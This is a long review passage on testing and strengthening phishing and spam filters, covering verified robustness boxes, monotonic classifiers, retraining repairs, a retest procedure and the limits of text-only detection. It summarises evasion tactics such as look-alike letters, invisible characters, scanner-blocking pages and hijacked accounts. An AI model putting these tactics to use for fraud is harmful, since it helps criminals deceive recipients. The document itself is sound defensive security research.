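The researchers generate rewrites of a question, ranging from typos to paraphrases by a language model, and compute an embedding for each. For every number in the embedding, they record the lowest value a and the highest value b across the question and its rewrites. These ranges form a box with one dimension for each number. If f(z) is the classifier's score at a point z and t is the threshold, the claim to prove is:

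**f(z) > t for every point z with aⱼ ≤ zⱼ ≤ bⱼ in every dimension j**

A box can be much larger than the group of points it encloses. If three rewrites have the two-number embeddings (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), the box is a square with an area of 4, although all three points lie on its diagonal. Casadio and colleagues therefore rotate the axes to line up with the directions in which the data vary most. Here, the rotation shrinks the box to the diagonal. The tightest shape around the points would be even better, but it takes too long to compute in many dimensions.

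A program called a verifier then attempts the proof. Incomplete verifiers, such as ERAN, follow an approximation of the box through the network, much as interval bound propagation does with ranges for single words. They either prove the claim or give no answer. Complete verifiers, such as Marabou, will either prove the claim or find a counterexample, a point in the box that gets the other verdict, if they have enough time. They can do this because each hidden unit in these networks outputs either zero or its input unchanged. Once the verifier assumes one of these two cases for every unit, only linear inequalities remain, and it can solve those exactly. A network with 128 hidden units has up to 2¹²⁸ combinations of cases, so the verifier has to rule out most of them in large groups.

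### Small enough to prove, large enough to matter

Casadio and colleagues built one box for each of 3,400 robot questions and 989 medical questions. Each embedding had 30 numbers. Each classifier had a single hidden layer of 128 units and only 4,226 adjustable parameters. For comparison, they also tried cubes of a fixed size around each question and one large box around all the questions. They generated 144,500 further rewrites of the robot questions and 11,209 of the medical ones, and counted how many fell inside any of the regions. The table shows the results with ERAN as the verifier.

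| Region | Robot: regions proved | Robot: rewrites inside | Medical: regions proved | Medical: rewrites inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes with sides of 0.01 | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| Cubes with sides of 0.1 | 0.0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Boxes around rewrites | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |
| One box around all questions | 0.0% | 50.9% | 0.0% | 37.1% |

Robustness is easy to prove over the smallest cubes, but they contain almost no rewrites, because in 30 dimensions making the sides ten times shorter makes the volume 10³⁰ times smaller. The largest box contains the most rewrites, but ERAN couldn't prove robustness over it. Boxes built from actual rewrites are a better compromise, and size isn't the only reason. The medical boxes had about 200 times the volume of the cubes with sides of 0.1, yet ERAN proved robustness over ten times as many of them.

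The shares of rewrites that fell inside the boxes are less impressive than they look, because they count every box, proved or not, and so don't show how many rewrites have a guarantee. Most of the rewrites were also small edits, and some may have been identical to those used to build the boxes, since a rule such as changing the verb's tense tends to produce the same sentence each time. In a later experiment, the researchers report that 70.6% of medical rewrites lay inside proved boxes. But these appear to be the same 15,530 rewrites used to build the boxes, so the figure mostly reflects how many boxes the verifier proved.

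A more precise verifier and a different kind of training both raised the share of boxes proved robust. The next table gives Marabou's results for the boxes around rewrites.

| Training | Robot boxes proved | Medical boxes proved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.7% | 61.6% |
| Rewrites added to the training data | 11.3% | 38.2% |
| Worst points in each box | 45.1% | 82.2% |

In the last row, training repeatedly searched each box for the point the classifier got most wrong and trained the classifier on it. Adding rewrites to the training data didn't help, probably because rewrites are individual points and the proof also has to hold everywhere between them. Casadio and colleagues conclude that knowledge of meaning was the key to successful training. Their medical results support this, but on the robot questions, training on plain cubes with sides of 0.1 did nearly as well (41.9%).

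After training, the share of boxes proved still depended on the verifier. On the best medical classifier, α,β-CROWN proved 88.4% of the boxes, Marabou 82.2% and ERAN 57.4%.

Training on boxes can also make a classifier flag more of everything. In the later experiment, recall on robot questions rose from 91.3% to 98.6%, but precision fell from 95.7% to 85.0%. If half of the test questions were about robots, as in the full dataset, the FPR rose from about 4% to about 17%. With a larger embedding model, precision fell to 60%. The researchers accept false alarms because a chatbot that refuses a harmless question does little damage, but an email filter with an FPR of 17% would be unusable.

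### What else is inside the box

Every email has an embedding, but most points in the embedding space don't correspond to any email. Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap, and it makes both successful and failed proofs harder to interpret. A successful proof covers infinitely many points, but perhaps only a few texts that anyone would write. When a proof fails, the verifier's counterexample may be a point that no text maps to, which a sender couldn't exploit.

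A box can also contain messages with a different meaning, a problem the researchers call embedding error. One proved box for robot questions contained "You a chump", a rewrite of "Are you a chump?". In the worst case, three boxes had this problem. The paper's rate of 0.09% is a share of all 3,400 boxes, of which the verifier had proved only about 740. The proved medical boxes contained no such errors. Errors could easily be more common with email, because a lure may closely imitate a real office message, whereas most non-medical questions are nothing like medical ones.

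Poor rewrites make the problem worse. Two annotators checked 50 paraphrases of robot questions written by Vicuna, an open chatbot. One judged that 20% no longer belonged in the class, and the other judged that 24% didn't. If a lure lost its harmful request when rewritten, the rewrite would stretch the box towards harmless mail. The researchers removed rewrites whose cosine similarity to the original was 0.6 or less, which raised the share of robot boxes proved from 15.9% to 21.9%. This cut-off may also have removed good rewrites.

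Suppose a tester has a language model write 24 rewrites of the parking email and builds a box from their embeddings. A verifier proves that the filter flags every point in the box. The same model then writes 100 fresh rewrites, and the embeddings of 8 fall inside the box. The filter is certain to catch those 8 and may catch many of the other 92, but the proof doesn't cover them. With 95% confidence, the box contains between about 3.5% and 15% of this model's rewrites of the email.

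A share of about 8% is what simple probability predicts. In one dimension, a new rewrite falls outside the range of n earlier ones only if it has the lowest or highest value of all n + 1, and the chance of that is 2/(n + 1). If the d numbers in the embedding vary independently, the chance that a new rewrite lands inside the box is:

**((n − 1) / (n + 1))ᵈ**

A box built from 24 rewrites in 30 dimensions has an 8.2% chance of containing a new rewrite. The tester would need 87 rewrites to raise that chance to 50%. With 384 dimensions, a common length for embeddings, a box built from 24 rewrites would almost never contain a new one, and reaching 50% would take about 1,100 rewrites. Each extra rewrite can only enlarge the box, which makes the proof harder.

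Casadio's shares were much higher than this formula gives for boxes built from six or seven sentences. The rewrites were small edits, which barely move an embedding, and each could fall inside any of hundreds or thousands of boxes. A test that freely rewrote a few lures would probably give results closer to the formula.

Suppose the tester checks some legitimate mail and finds the facilities office's real permit reminder inside the box. The filter is certain to flag it. Retraining the filter to deliver the reminder would make the claim about this box false, so the tester has to change the box. Casadio and colleagues do this by moving one side of the box just far enough to exclude the legitimate message, choosing the side that loses the fewest phishing messages. But they warn that rewordings of the excluded message may still be inside. If the filter correctly delivers one of those, the verifier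 can never prove that the filter flags everything in the box.

### The embedding model is outside the proof

The verifier analyses only the small classifier that receives the embedding, not the embedding model that turns an email into a point. The smallest embedding model in Casadio's study had 22 million parameters, about 5,000 times as many as the classifier. The researchers say the verifier α,β-CROWN can handle networks with at most tens of millions of parameters. The basic version of BERT has 110 million, and many large language models have billions.

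The proof doesn't show whether the embedding of a new rewrite will fall inside the proved box. A tester can compute the embedding of any rewrite and check, but running the filter on it is just as easy. For rewrites that don't exist yet, the tester can only estimate the share that will fall inside. That share can't be higher than the filter's recall on the same rewrites, because the filter catches everything in a proved box. For ordinary rewrites, a statistical bound based on the filter's verdicts is therefore at least as informative as an estimate of that share.

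A proved box is more useful against an adaptive attacker, because no amount of searching will find a rewrite inside it that gets past the filter. In the parking example, however, 92% of ordinary rewrites are already outside the box, so the attacker can get outside without trying but still has to find a rewrite that the filter misses.

An operator could also get the same guarantee without a verifier by adding a rule that flags every message inside the box. Casadio and colleagues suggest a similar filter that uses both the proved boxes and the classifier. Such a rule would work even for boxes that a verifier can't prove, although it would also flag any innocent email inside them. Verification may be more useful for finding weak regions and improving training. If the operator updates the embedding model, the same emails map to different points, so the tester has to build and prove every box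 again.

### Properties that hold for every message

*Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) proves properties that hold for every possible input, rather than only for inputs within a region. This includes inputs unlike anything in the training or test data. The classifiers use named features, such as a Twitter account's number of followers, instead of embeddings.

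One of these properties is monotonicity, which means that raising a chosen feature can never lower the score. For a feature j, it requires:

**if xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ and all other features are equal, then s(x) ≤ s(x′)**

In an email filter, the feature could be the number of links to recently registered domains. Adding such a link could then never help a sender get past the filter. The rule can also work in the opposite direction, so that the score never rises as a domain gets older.

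Some of the properties are meant to make evasion expensive. The researchers analysed 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts on an underground forum and found that accounts with more followers cost more. They required that the spam score never rise as the number of followers increases, so a spammer can lower the score through this feature only by buying a more expensive account.

Other features are easy to change, such as the length of the profile description or the share of tweets with links. Chen, Liao and colleagues required that if the classifier is at least 98% confident that an account is malicious, changing any one of these features can't make it classify the account as legitimate. A stricter property also covers changes to several of these features at once, unless the changes include features from both of two chosen groups.

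The classifier adds up the values of if-then rules, each of which compares features with thresholds. Infinitely many inputs are possible, but these comparisons have only finitely many combinations of true and false results. A solver can therefore search all the combinations for a pair of inputs that violates the property. If it finds one, training continues with a constraint that rules out the violation, and the solver searches again. The process may fail to produce a classifier, but any classifier it produces has the property.

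The researchers tested the method on websites that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency, on Twitter spam accounts and on spam links in tweets. The table compares their classifiers with XGBoost, a standard method that doesn't guarantee any properties.

| Task and properties | Recall, XGBoost | Recall, with properties | FPR, XGBoost | FPR, with properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining websites, four properties | 100% | 100% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
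| Spam accounts, five properties | 87.0% | 81.6% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Spam links, monotonicity only | 99.0% | 96.3% | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| Spam links, cheap changes only | 99.0% | 97.6% | 1.5% | 5.4% |

The researchers call the loss in performance modest, which is fair for the spam accounts. The false positive rate more than doubled for the other two tasks, rising about tenfold for the mining websites. Training also took much longer, with a median of 25 minutes for the mining websites and three days for the spam links, compared with about a minute for XGBoost.

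These properties limit how the score can change, but they don't guarantee that the classifier catches any phishing. A classifier that gave every message the same low score would satisfy all of them.

### Why wording is harder

Domain age, failed sender checks and the number of suspicious links would suit this approach, because each has a clear direction and takes the sender some money or effort to change. The numbers in an embedding have no such direction, since a higher value for the seventeenth number, for example, doesn't generally make an email more suspicious.

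Robustness is easier to prove for filters that use word counts. If adding a word could never lower the phishing score, the padding attacks that Lowd and Meek studied would stop working. But the filter could then no longer treat any word as a sign of legitimate mail, which would probably cause more false alarms. And a rewrite could still lower the score by removing suspicious words.

The property about easy changes has a different problem. A sender can use a language model to change all of an email's wording with very little effort, so the property would have to allow every wording feature to change at once. If the filter confidently flagged one email, it would then have to flag every other text with the same sender, links and attachments. That makes sense when the link leads to a known phishing site, but not when a criminal has taken over a colleague's account and asks for a payment by reply,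 because the colleague's genuine emails may have the same technical features. The filter would have to flag those genuine emails too, or never be confident about the fraudulent one.

### Text benchmarks and deployed filters

Developers of verifiers compare their tools each year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Casadio and colleagues contributed its first text benchmark, safeNLP, in 2024. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes 25 benchmarks, of which safeNLP was the only one for text. SafeNLP has 1,080 boxes built from the robot and medical questions, and verifiers have 20 seconds for each. Its two networks have about 4,000 parameters each, while the largest image network in the competition has 138 million.

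*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least one team entered safeNLP again in 2026. The organisers also tightened the rules for counterexamples that year. Because computers round numbers, earlier competitions had accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small margin. In principle, one verifier could prove a claim while another refuted it, and both answers could count as correct. A tester can reduce this risk by requiring every point in a box to score clearly above the threshold.

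None of these studies verified a deployed email filter. Their text classifiers handled questions to chatbots, and the global properties applied to websites, Twitter accounts and links. Fact-checking has a similar gap. *SoK: Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 121 works and found that most of the necessary methods exist in other fields, but that researchers have rarely applied them to fact-checking systems.

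Many email filters put a small classifier on top of an embedding model, and size alone would not prevent someone from verifying that classifier. Even with 384 inputs, a classifier like Casadio's would have only about 50,000 parameters. A filter that prompts a large language model for a verdict has no small final classifier to verify separately.

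## Strengthening the filter and testing the repair

When a test finds phishing emails that get past a filter, the operator will want to repair the filter and then claim that the new version is more robust. Most published repairs retrain the filter on altered messages, clean up the text before classifying it, or combine several filters. The evidence for these repairs comes mainly from tests with misspellings and single-word swaps, which are much smaller changes than a language model makes when it rewords a whole email.

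### Adding machine-written phishing to the training data

*PEEK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that produces extra phishing emails for training filters. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, writes the emails while a second network learns to distinguish them from real phishing, and the two train against each other. ChatGPT then discards any email that it doesn't classify as phishing. It accepted 85% of the emails, compared with 21% when Llama had no special training. The system writes new emails rather than rewriting particular lures.

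The researchers retrained three phishing detectors on this material and attacked them with four automatic tools that alter words or characters. They had not applied these tools to the generated training emails. Retraining raised the accuracy of a detector built on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, from 54% to 91% without an attack and from 46% to 77% under one of the attacks. The attack overturned about 15% of the detector's correct verdicts both before and after retraining, so retraining made it a better classifier without making it clearly harder to fool. (The paper gives attack success rates of 14.8% and 8.8%, but the second doesn't fit its accuracy figures.) A detector built on ALBERT, another relative of BERT, did become more robust. The same attack overturned two thirds of its correct verdicts before retraining and 38% afterwards.

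For two of the three detectors, the researchers also used different training settings for different attacks, but an operator has to use the same version of a detector against every attack. The paper gives no false-positive rate.

### Adversarial training and random typos

Adversarial training alters each training example in the way that most confuses the classifier, then trains the classifier on the result. Words can't change by a tiny amount, but their embeddings can. Sajad U P (2025), in *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection*, applied this method to DistilBERT. If g is the direction in which moving the embeddings raises the classifier's error fastest, and ‖g‖ is its length, the shift is:

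**δ = 0.01 × g / ‖g‖**

Training then reduces the error on the original email plus half the error on the shifted version. Separately, the method corrupts about 10% of the characters in 30% of the training emails. The table shows accuracy with each part alone and with both.

| Training | Clean test mail | 10% of characters corrupted | 20% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.0% | 84.2% | 54.5% |
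| Shifted embeddings | 98.0% | 87.8% | 60.5% |
| Corrupted characters | 97.9% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| Both | 98.1% | 97.0% | 93.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from the corrupted characters, and the test used the same kinds of corruption as the training. A second experiment, which the paper calls cross-domain, apparently retrained both classifiers on the new collection, so it doesn't show how well the repair works on unfamiliar mail.

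The study reports only accuracy, not how many legitimate emails were wrongly flagged. About 61% of the emails were legitimate, so a filter that delivered everything would score about 61%, higher than the ordinary classifier's 54.5%. The ordinary classifier must have flagged at least 10% of the legitimate emails, even if it missed every phishing email. The repaired classifier's accuracy doesn't show how many of its errors were false alarms and how many were missed phishing emails.

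Sajad U P acknowledges that the method doesn't fully cover paraphrasing or optimised attacks. In one of the paper's examples, the repaired classifier delivered a calmly worded phishing email about a subscription renewal. Training on the worst points in a larger region, as Casadio and colleagues did for their proofs, can raise the false positive rate sharply.

### Reading letters instead of words

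A misspelling can turn a word that the filter recognizes into fragments that it doesn't. A character-level model reads the email letter by letter, so it can still recognize most of a misspelled word. In *Every Character Counts*, Chiper and Ionescu (2025) trained three such models, small enough to run in a browser extension, on mail from 11 public collections.

All three models were still vulnerable to a tool that changed up to 10% of an email's characters. They became much more robust after the researchers added altered copies of 40% of the phishing emails to the training data. The copies contained the same four kinds of change as the attack, so this result doesn't show how the models would handle a different attack. The training, validation and test sets add up to 232,769 emails, more than the 227,973 the researchers had before removing duplicates, so some test emails may have had copies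 in the training data.

Because only phishing emails had altered copies, a model could learn that garbled text means phishing. It might then flag emails from a colleague who types badly. Testers should measure such a filter's false positive rate on legitimate mail with ordinary typos.

### Correcting the text first

The filter in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* corrects spelling and splits run-together words before it classifies an email. To test this, the researchers altered phishing emails until the emails fooled a classifier, then cleaned up the successful ones and classified them again. For one attack tool, a small neural network recognised 18% of these emails after ordinary clean-up, while a version trained on corrected text recognised 89% after spelling correction and word splitting.

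The attack tool had searched for changes that fooled the classifier without the spelling corrector. In that setup, the attack succeeded 95% of the time against the version trained on corrected text, compared with 69% against the ordinary version. A sender who sees the whole filter's verdicts would keep the misspellings that survive correction and drop the others.

On unaltered mail, spelling correction raised the network's recall on later phishing from 90.1% to 93.1% but lowered its precision, which implies that the FPR rose from 3.6% to 5.5%. The filter caught about 136 more phishing emails but raised about 435 more false alarms. The correction does little against a language model's rewrites, because they rarely contain misspellings.

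### Giving paraphrases the same score

Pinneri and Louizos worked on paraphrases directly. They trained guard models, which check whether a chatbot's answers are safe, to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score. In a simple version of this method, x₁ to xₖ are the paraphrases, c is the target score, and training reduces:

**(s(x₁) − c)² + … + (s(xₖ) − c)²**

The choice of target score affects how much phishing the filter catches. Suppose four versions of the parking email score 0.72, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.47, and the threshold is 0.60, so the filter catches only the first. Training towards the average, 0.56, would make the filter consistent, but it would then miss all four. Pinneri and Louizos also found that simple averages could make guard models less safe, and they chose a target that allows for skewed scores. Training towards that target made the scores vary less, including across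 styles of rewording that the training had not used.

The paraphrases in that study were not attempts at evasion. Average accuracy rose slightly, but that doesn't show whether false alarms rose or fell. The operator of a phishing filter knows that every version of a phishing email is phishing, and can set a high target score for all of them. But the training then needs legitimate mail with a low target score too, or the filter could learn to score everything high.

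### Real messaging apps, and attacks that survive delivery

Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, tested products that people use, though for text messages rather than email. They count phishing as a type of spam. They sent messages to three apps from a newly registered SIM card, so that the apps could not rely on the sender's reputation, and recorded by hand which messages each app flagged. They also tested three online services designed for email or general text.

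| Filter | Type | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo | App | 92.0% | 4.1% |
| VeroSMS | App | 76.4% | 13.0% |
| SMS Shield | App | 72.6% | 7.9% |
| Plino | Service | 83.4% | 65.0% |
| OOPSpam | Service | 31.3% | 0.5% |
| SpamHunter | Service | 14.6% | 7.9% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives Plino a false positive rate of 31%. That figure appears to be false alarms as a share of all messages rather than of legitimate messages only, which roughly halves the rate.

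The researchers then altered several hundred spam messages in nine ways, leaving links and contact details unchanged. Six kinds of change were visible, such as an extra space or a swapped word. The other three were meant to be invisible to the reader, so the researchers checked whether they survived the journey from one phone to another. Invisible characters and look-alike letters from other alphabets arrived intact on both an Android phone and an iPhone. Control characters that reverse the order of the text did not even survive being entered into the sending app, so the researchers excluded them from the realistic attacks. (Oddly, the paper still reports how often the apps caught messages altered this way.)

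Look-alike letters reduced Mezo's recall from 89.6% to 41.2%, and the other two apps' from about 79% to between 40% and 43%. Word swaps did less damage, leaving recall between 68.6% and 72.5%. All the messages came from one SIM card in one country, and other networks may handle unusual characters differently.

### Holding out a whole family of attacks

Salman and colleagues also trained their own BERT classifier and repaired it in two ways. They trained one version on all nine kinds of change. They trained the other on only two, extra letters and invisible characters, so they could use the remaining seven to test whether the repair carried over to unfamiliar attacks. The table gives recall on some of the altered spam.

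| Change | Ordinary BERT | Trained on two kinds | Trained on all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra letters (one of the two) | 96.9% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Invisible characters (one of the two) | 94.9% | 98.7% | 94.6% |
| Extra spaces | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Deleted letters | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Word swaps | 97.2% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Look-alike letters | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

The researchers conclude that robustness transfers almost completely within a family of similar changes but much less to changes in how the letters are encoded. The classifier trained on two kinds of change still missed a fifth of the messages with look-alike letters, so an operator couldn't rely on it. However, the visible changes had barely hurt the ordinary BERT, so there was little to repair. The largest improvement from training on other attacks, 38 points, was on look-alike letters.

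Training on all nine kinds raised the FPR from 0.30% to 0.82%. The paper is inconsistent about whether the extra training messages for this version came from the training set or the test set. If they came from the test set, the results in the last column are too favourable.

Changes in encoding have a simpler repair than training. Before classifying a message, the filter can delete invisible characters and convert look-alike letters to a standard form. Let N(x) be the converted text of message x. If N(x′) = N(x), the filter gives x and x′ the same score, however many letters the sender replaced. This amounts to a proof, without sampling, for every replacement in the conversion table, but it doesn't cover replacements missing from the table. The conversion also must not garble legitimate mail in Russian or Greek.

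### Flagging on a single vote

The last repair in the SMS study is an ensemble, a group of classifiers that vote. Under its "minority" rule, one vote is enough to flag a message, so a sender has to evade every classifier. The researchers expected this to be difficult because changes that evade one classifier often fail against another that splits text into words differently.

They combined the BERT trained on two kinds of change with two other types of classifier. On look-alike letters, the three classifiers caught 79.7%, 72.4% and 33.4% individually and 88.6% together. The ensemble missed about 11%, but would have missed about 4% if the classifiers' misses had been unrelated, so they shared many weaknesses. With a majority rule, the same ensemble caught 48.6%.

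Such an ensemble also inherits every member's false alarms, so its FPR is at least as high as its worst member's and can be as high as the sum of all its members' rates.

| Filter | FPR | Share of flags that are right if 5% of messages are spam |
|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on all kinds of change | 0.8% | 86% |
| Ensemble of three | 2.9% | 64% |
| Ensemble of seven | 11.4% | 32% |

The seven classifiers' published false positive rates add up to 6.4%, so the 11.4% figure can't come from the same models and messages. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, though clearly high.

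Testers should also compare an ensemble that flags a message on one vote with a single classifier at the same FPR. Lowering BERT's threshold until it flagged 2.9% of legitimate messages would also have raised its recall, perhaps by as much. The BERT trained on every kind of change caught 99.5% of the messages with look-alike letters by itself, so the ensemble is mainly useful against attacks that nobody has thought to train on.

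### How a repair can look better than it is

A repaired filter may have learned only to recognise the model that wrote its new training mail. In PEEK, three other detectors were 99% accurate after training on the system's emails, but their task was to tell those same emails from human-written phishing. This shows that they could recognise PEEK's writing, but not that they would catch phishing emails from another model, or even that they could tell phishing from legitimate mail.

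Testing on rewrites of emails from the training data has a similar effect, as Hakim and colleagues found with their original random split. Filters that score emails by their similarity to known phishing are especially likely to benefit, because a rewrite may closely match the stored phishing email it came from.

Another mistake is to keep the old threshold after retraining. Suppose an operator adds three rewrites of every phishing email to the training data but no legitimate mail. The data now contain four times as much phishing, so a classifier that estimates probabilities will assign every email a higher probability of being phishing. If the rewrites have no other effect, the odds it assigns to each email being phishing rise fourfold.

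The table shows the effect on 1,000 new rewrites and 10,000 legitimate emails, assuming the log odds follow two bell curves of equal width with averages three standard deviations apart.

| Filter | Rewrites caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 750 | 100 |
| After the repair, old threshold | 872 | 311 |
| After the repair, threshold reset to an FPR of 1% | 750 | 100 |

The filter can't tell phishing from legitimate mail any better than before, even though recall appears to rise by 12 points. The operator could have achieved the same result by lowering the old filter's threshold. Giving phishing and legitimate mail equal total weight in training, as Sajad U P did, prevents this shift, but other kinds of retraining can move the scores.

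Finally, a repaired filter can pass a test because nobody has attacked it since the repair. Salman and colleagues tested their fully retrained BERT on altered messages they had generated before retraining it. Such a test shows that retraining fixed the old weaknesses, but a sender would look for new ones.

### A retest procedure

A retest can avoid all of these mistakes, but the tester has to set aside test mail before the repair, because mail used to train the filter can't be used to test it later.

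1. **Set material aside.** Group each lure with all its rewrites and near-copies, and keep some whole groups out of training. Also keep out at least one rewriting model and one family of changes, such as free rewriting or altered encoding. Reserve two samples of recent legitimate mail.
2. **Repair the filter with the rest.** Choose the training settings without looking at the reserved material, and use one version of the filter for every attack.
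3. **Reset the threshold.** Use the first sample of legitimate mail to set the old and new filters to the same target FPR. Measure both on the second sample. With 2,000 emails, 20 false alarms from one filter and 30 from the other could easily be chance.
4. **Compare the two filters on the reserved rewrites.** Check first that each rewrite still makes the harmful request. Report results separately for each rewriting model and family of changes, and count the lures that only the old filter catches as well as those that only the new one catches.
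5. **Attack the new filter from scratch.** The search has to face the complete filter, including any spelling correction, text conversion or voting, with the same number of attempts and the same feedback as the search against the old one. Run the old successful lures again too, but report them separately.
6. **Replace the reserved material after using it.** If the operator studies the misses and repairs the filter again, those lures have become training data, and the next retest needs new ones.

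A repaired filter may do well on a single held-out rewriting model by luck, so a tester with enough computing time can repeat the repair several times, holding out a different model each time, and report the lowest recall.

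## Judging the whole mail system and its certificates

A filter that reads only the text can't catch some phishing, however well it is trained. Suppose a supplier emails a customer's accounts department asking it to pay an invoice. An impostor who has seen one of the supplier's emails sends the same words with a different bank account number. The text of the two emails differs only in that number, which the filter has no way to check.

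### The limit on reading text alone

The overlap between honest and fraudulent text limits the recall of every text-only filter, including filters that nobody has built yet. Let P(x) be the probability that a phishing email has the text x, and Q(x) the probability that a legitimate email has it. The total variation distance between the two is:

**TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, summed over all possible texts x**

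It is 0 if phishing and legitimate mail use the same texts equally often, and 1 if they have no text in common.

A text-only filter amounts to a list of texts that it flags. Its recall is the sum of P(x) over the list, and its FPR is the sum of Q(x), so recall minus FPR is the sum of P(x) − Q(x). This sum is largest when the list contains exactly those texts that are more common in phishing than in legitimate mail, and it then equals the total variation distance. Therefore:

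**recall ≤ FPR + TV**

If the distance is 0.4 and the operator accepts an FPR of 0.1%, recall can't exceed 40.1%. A larger model or better training data can't raise this limit. Random verdicts don't help either, because a filter that decides partly at random is an average of several fixed lists.

Even 40.1% may be unachievable. In the toy example below, the distance is also 0.4, and all emails of the same kind have the same text.

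| Text | Share of phishing | Share of legitimate mail |
|---|---|---|
| Request to pay an invoice | 40% | 20% |
| Request to log in | 30% | 10% |
| Anything else | 30% | 70% |

A filter that flags both kinds of request has a recall of 70% and an FPR of 30%. To get its FPR down to 0.1%, it would have to flag only one login request in a hundred, which would lower its recall to 0.3%. Recall comes close to the limit only if about 40% of phishing uses texts that honest senders never write.

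### Why many lures remain distinguishable

Nobody can measure the total variation distance for real mail directly, because there are too many possible texts, but any filter's recall minus its FPR gives an estimated lower bound. Hakim and colleagues' Llama filter caught 83.7% of the phishing in DataPhish at an FPR of 0.2%, so the distance in that collection is probably at least about 0.83, counting link domains as part of the text.

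Phishing and legitimate mail differ this much partly because most criminals don't copy real business mail. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* sorted 2.9 million reported phishing emails by theme. Romance accounted for 11.9% and rewards for 9.9%, and an office receives few legitimate emails about either. Messages posing as internal business made up only 0.2%, although people may be less likely to notice and report those. An impostor also rarely knows which suppliers a company uses or how they write, and has to ask for something that most legitimate emails don't.

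None of this is guaranteed to last, because the distance between fraudulent and honest mail depends on what senders write. A sender who copies a genuine invoice can bring that distance close to zero for invoice fraud. A filter would then flag about the same share of fraudulent invoices as of honest ones.

The limit also assumes that the filter judges each message separately and sees only its text. Extra information can increase the distance but never reduce it. Suppose honest and fraudulent invoices have identical wording, but 95% of the honest ones and 5% of the fraudulent ones come from an address the customer has dealt with before. Flagging invoices from unknown addresses would catch 95% of the fraud at an FPR of 5%. That rate is too high for blocking messages, but it might be acceptable for a warning to check the account number by phone.

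### What a sender has to do to pass the other checks

| Signal | What a good result shows | How phishing can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| SPF, DKIM and DMARC | The mail comes from the domain it names | The sender owns the domain or uses a genuine mail service |
| Domain age | The domain isn't new | The sender registered it early or took over an old site |
| Link inspection | The scanner found nothing harmful | The page keeps scanners out, or there is no link |
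| Past correspondence | The recipient knows the address | The sender has taken over a known account |
| Claimed identity | The named organisation uses this domain | The message names nobody, or comes from a hijacked account |

The first three are easy to satisfy. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) examined phishing that got past commercial filters at a large travel-technology company and four other companies whose mail it protects. Together they receive over 60 million emails a month. Filters removed 17% of these, employees reported about 14,000 of the rest as suspicious, and analysts confirmed about 500 of those reports as malicious. That is roughly one delivered email in 100,000, but the filters' true miss rate is unknown because nobody counted the phishing that employees didn't report.

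All of the reported messages passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC. A pass is therefore weak evidence of honesty, although the three standards aren't useless, since the filters may have removed many messages that failed them. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) gives two more recent examples. In one, someone used the business software Jira to send a fake warning about a suspended web domain, so the email carried a valid signature from Jira's owner, Atlassian. In the other, a purchase order sent from a Microsoft 365 account that was probably hijacked passed all three checks. Its link was inside an attached Word document.

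Domain age is more informative than Boulila and colleagues suggest. The median phishing domain was about 24 days old when the emails arrived, which they interpret as careful preparation to avoid age checks. However, some security firms treat domains as new for 90 days. That rule would have raised suspicion about roughly four fifths of the phishing domains, since only 102 of the 522 were older. It would also have affected legitimate new websites, which may be why the filters didn't block the emails on age alone. At least 20 of the oldest domains belonged to small businesses whose sites criminals had taken over.

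Link inspection had nothing to check in about half of the 5,181 malicious emails, which contained no link or other web content and typically tried to start a conversation that would lead to fraud. Of the 1,267 emails that led to pages for stealing passwords, 74% used Cloudflare Turnstile, a free service that honest websites also use to keep automated visitors out. Turnstile may also block security scanners from reaching the fake login page. Some emails put the link in a malformed QR code that phones could read but two of three leading security products could not. The vendors have since fixed this.

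Link checks probably explain part of the high share of emails without links, because they remove phishing with bad links and leave the rest. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* did not select emails for having got past a particular filter. In that study, 18% of emails asked only for an action without a link, such as phoning a number, replying or opening an attachment. Another 4% combined a link with a second route. Invoice lures used links much less than most, and 59% of them asked the reader to get in touch by phone or a messaging service.

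Boulila and colleagues also found that nearly three quarters of the 1,551 emails with a working phishing page led to a copy of one of the five companies' own login pages. About 30% of those copies loaded the logo or background from the real company's servers, a signal the senders had overlooked. The company could spot such a copy in its own server logs, whatever the email said.

Past correspondence is harder to fake, but a hijacked account comes with a real history. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (2019) presented a detector for phishing sent from such accounts. It needed only an organisation's past emails and performed about ten times better than earlier work. Some of the attackers in the study answered recipients who asked whether an email was genuine, and deleted the evidence from the account owner's mailbox. If the fraudulent invoice comes from the supplier's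 real account, in an existing thread, every signal in the table may look good. The customer then has to confirm the new bank details by calling a phone number it already had.

### Checking who the sender claims to be

*PiMRef* checks one factual claim in an email, the sender's identity. A language model of modest size reads the email as it appears on the screen and picks out the organisation that the sender claims to represent and any request for action. The filter then looks up the organisation's official email domains in a knowledge base and flags the email if two conditions hold:

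1. The sender's domain is not one of the official ones.
2. The email asks the reader to do something.

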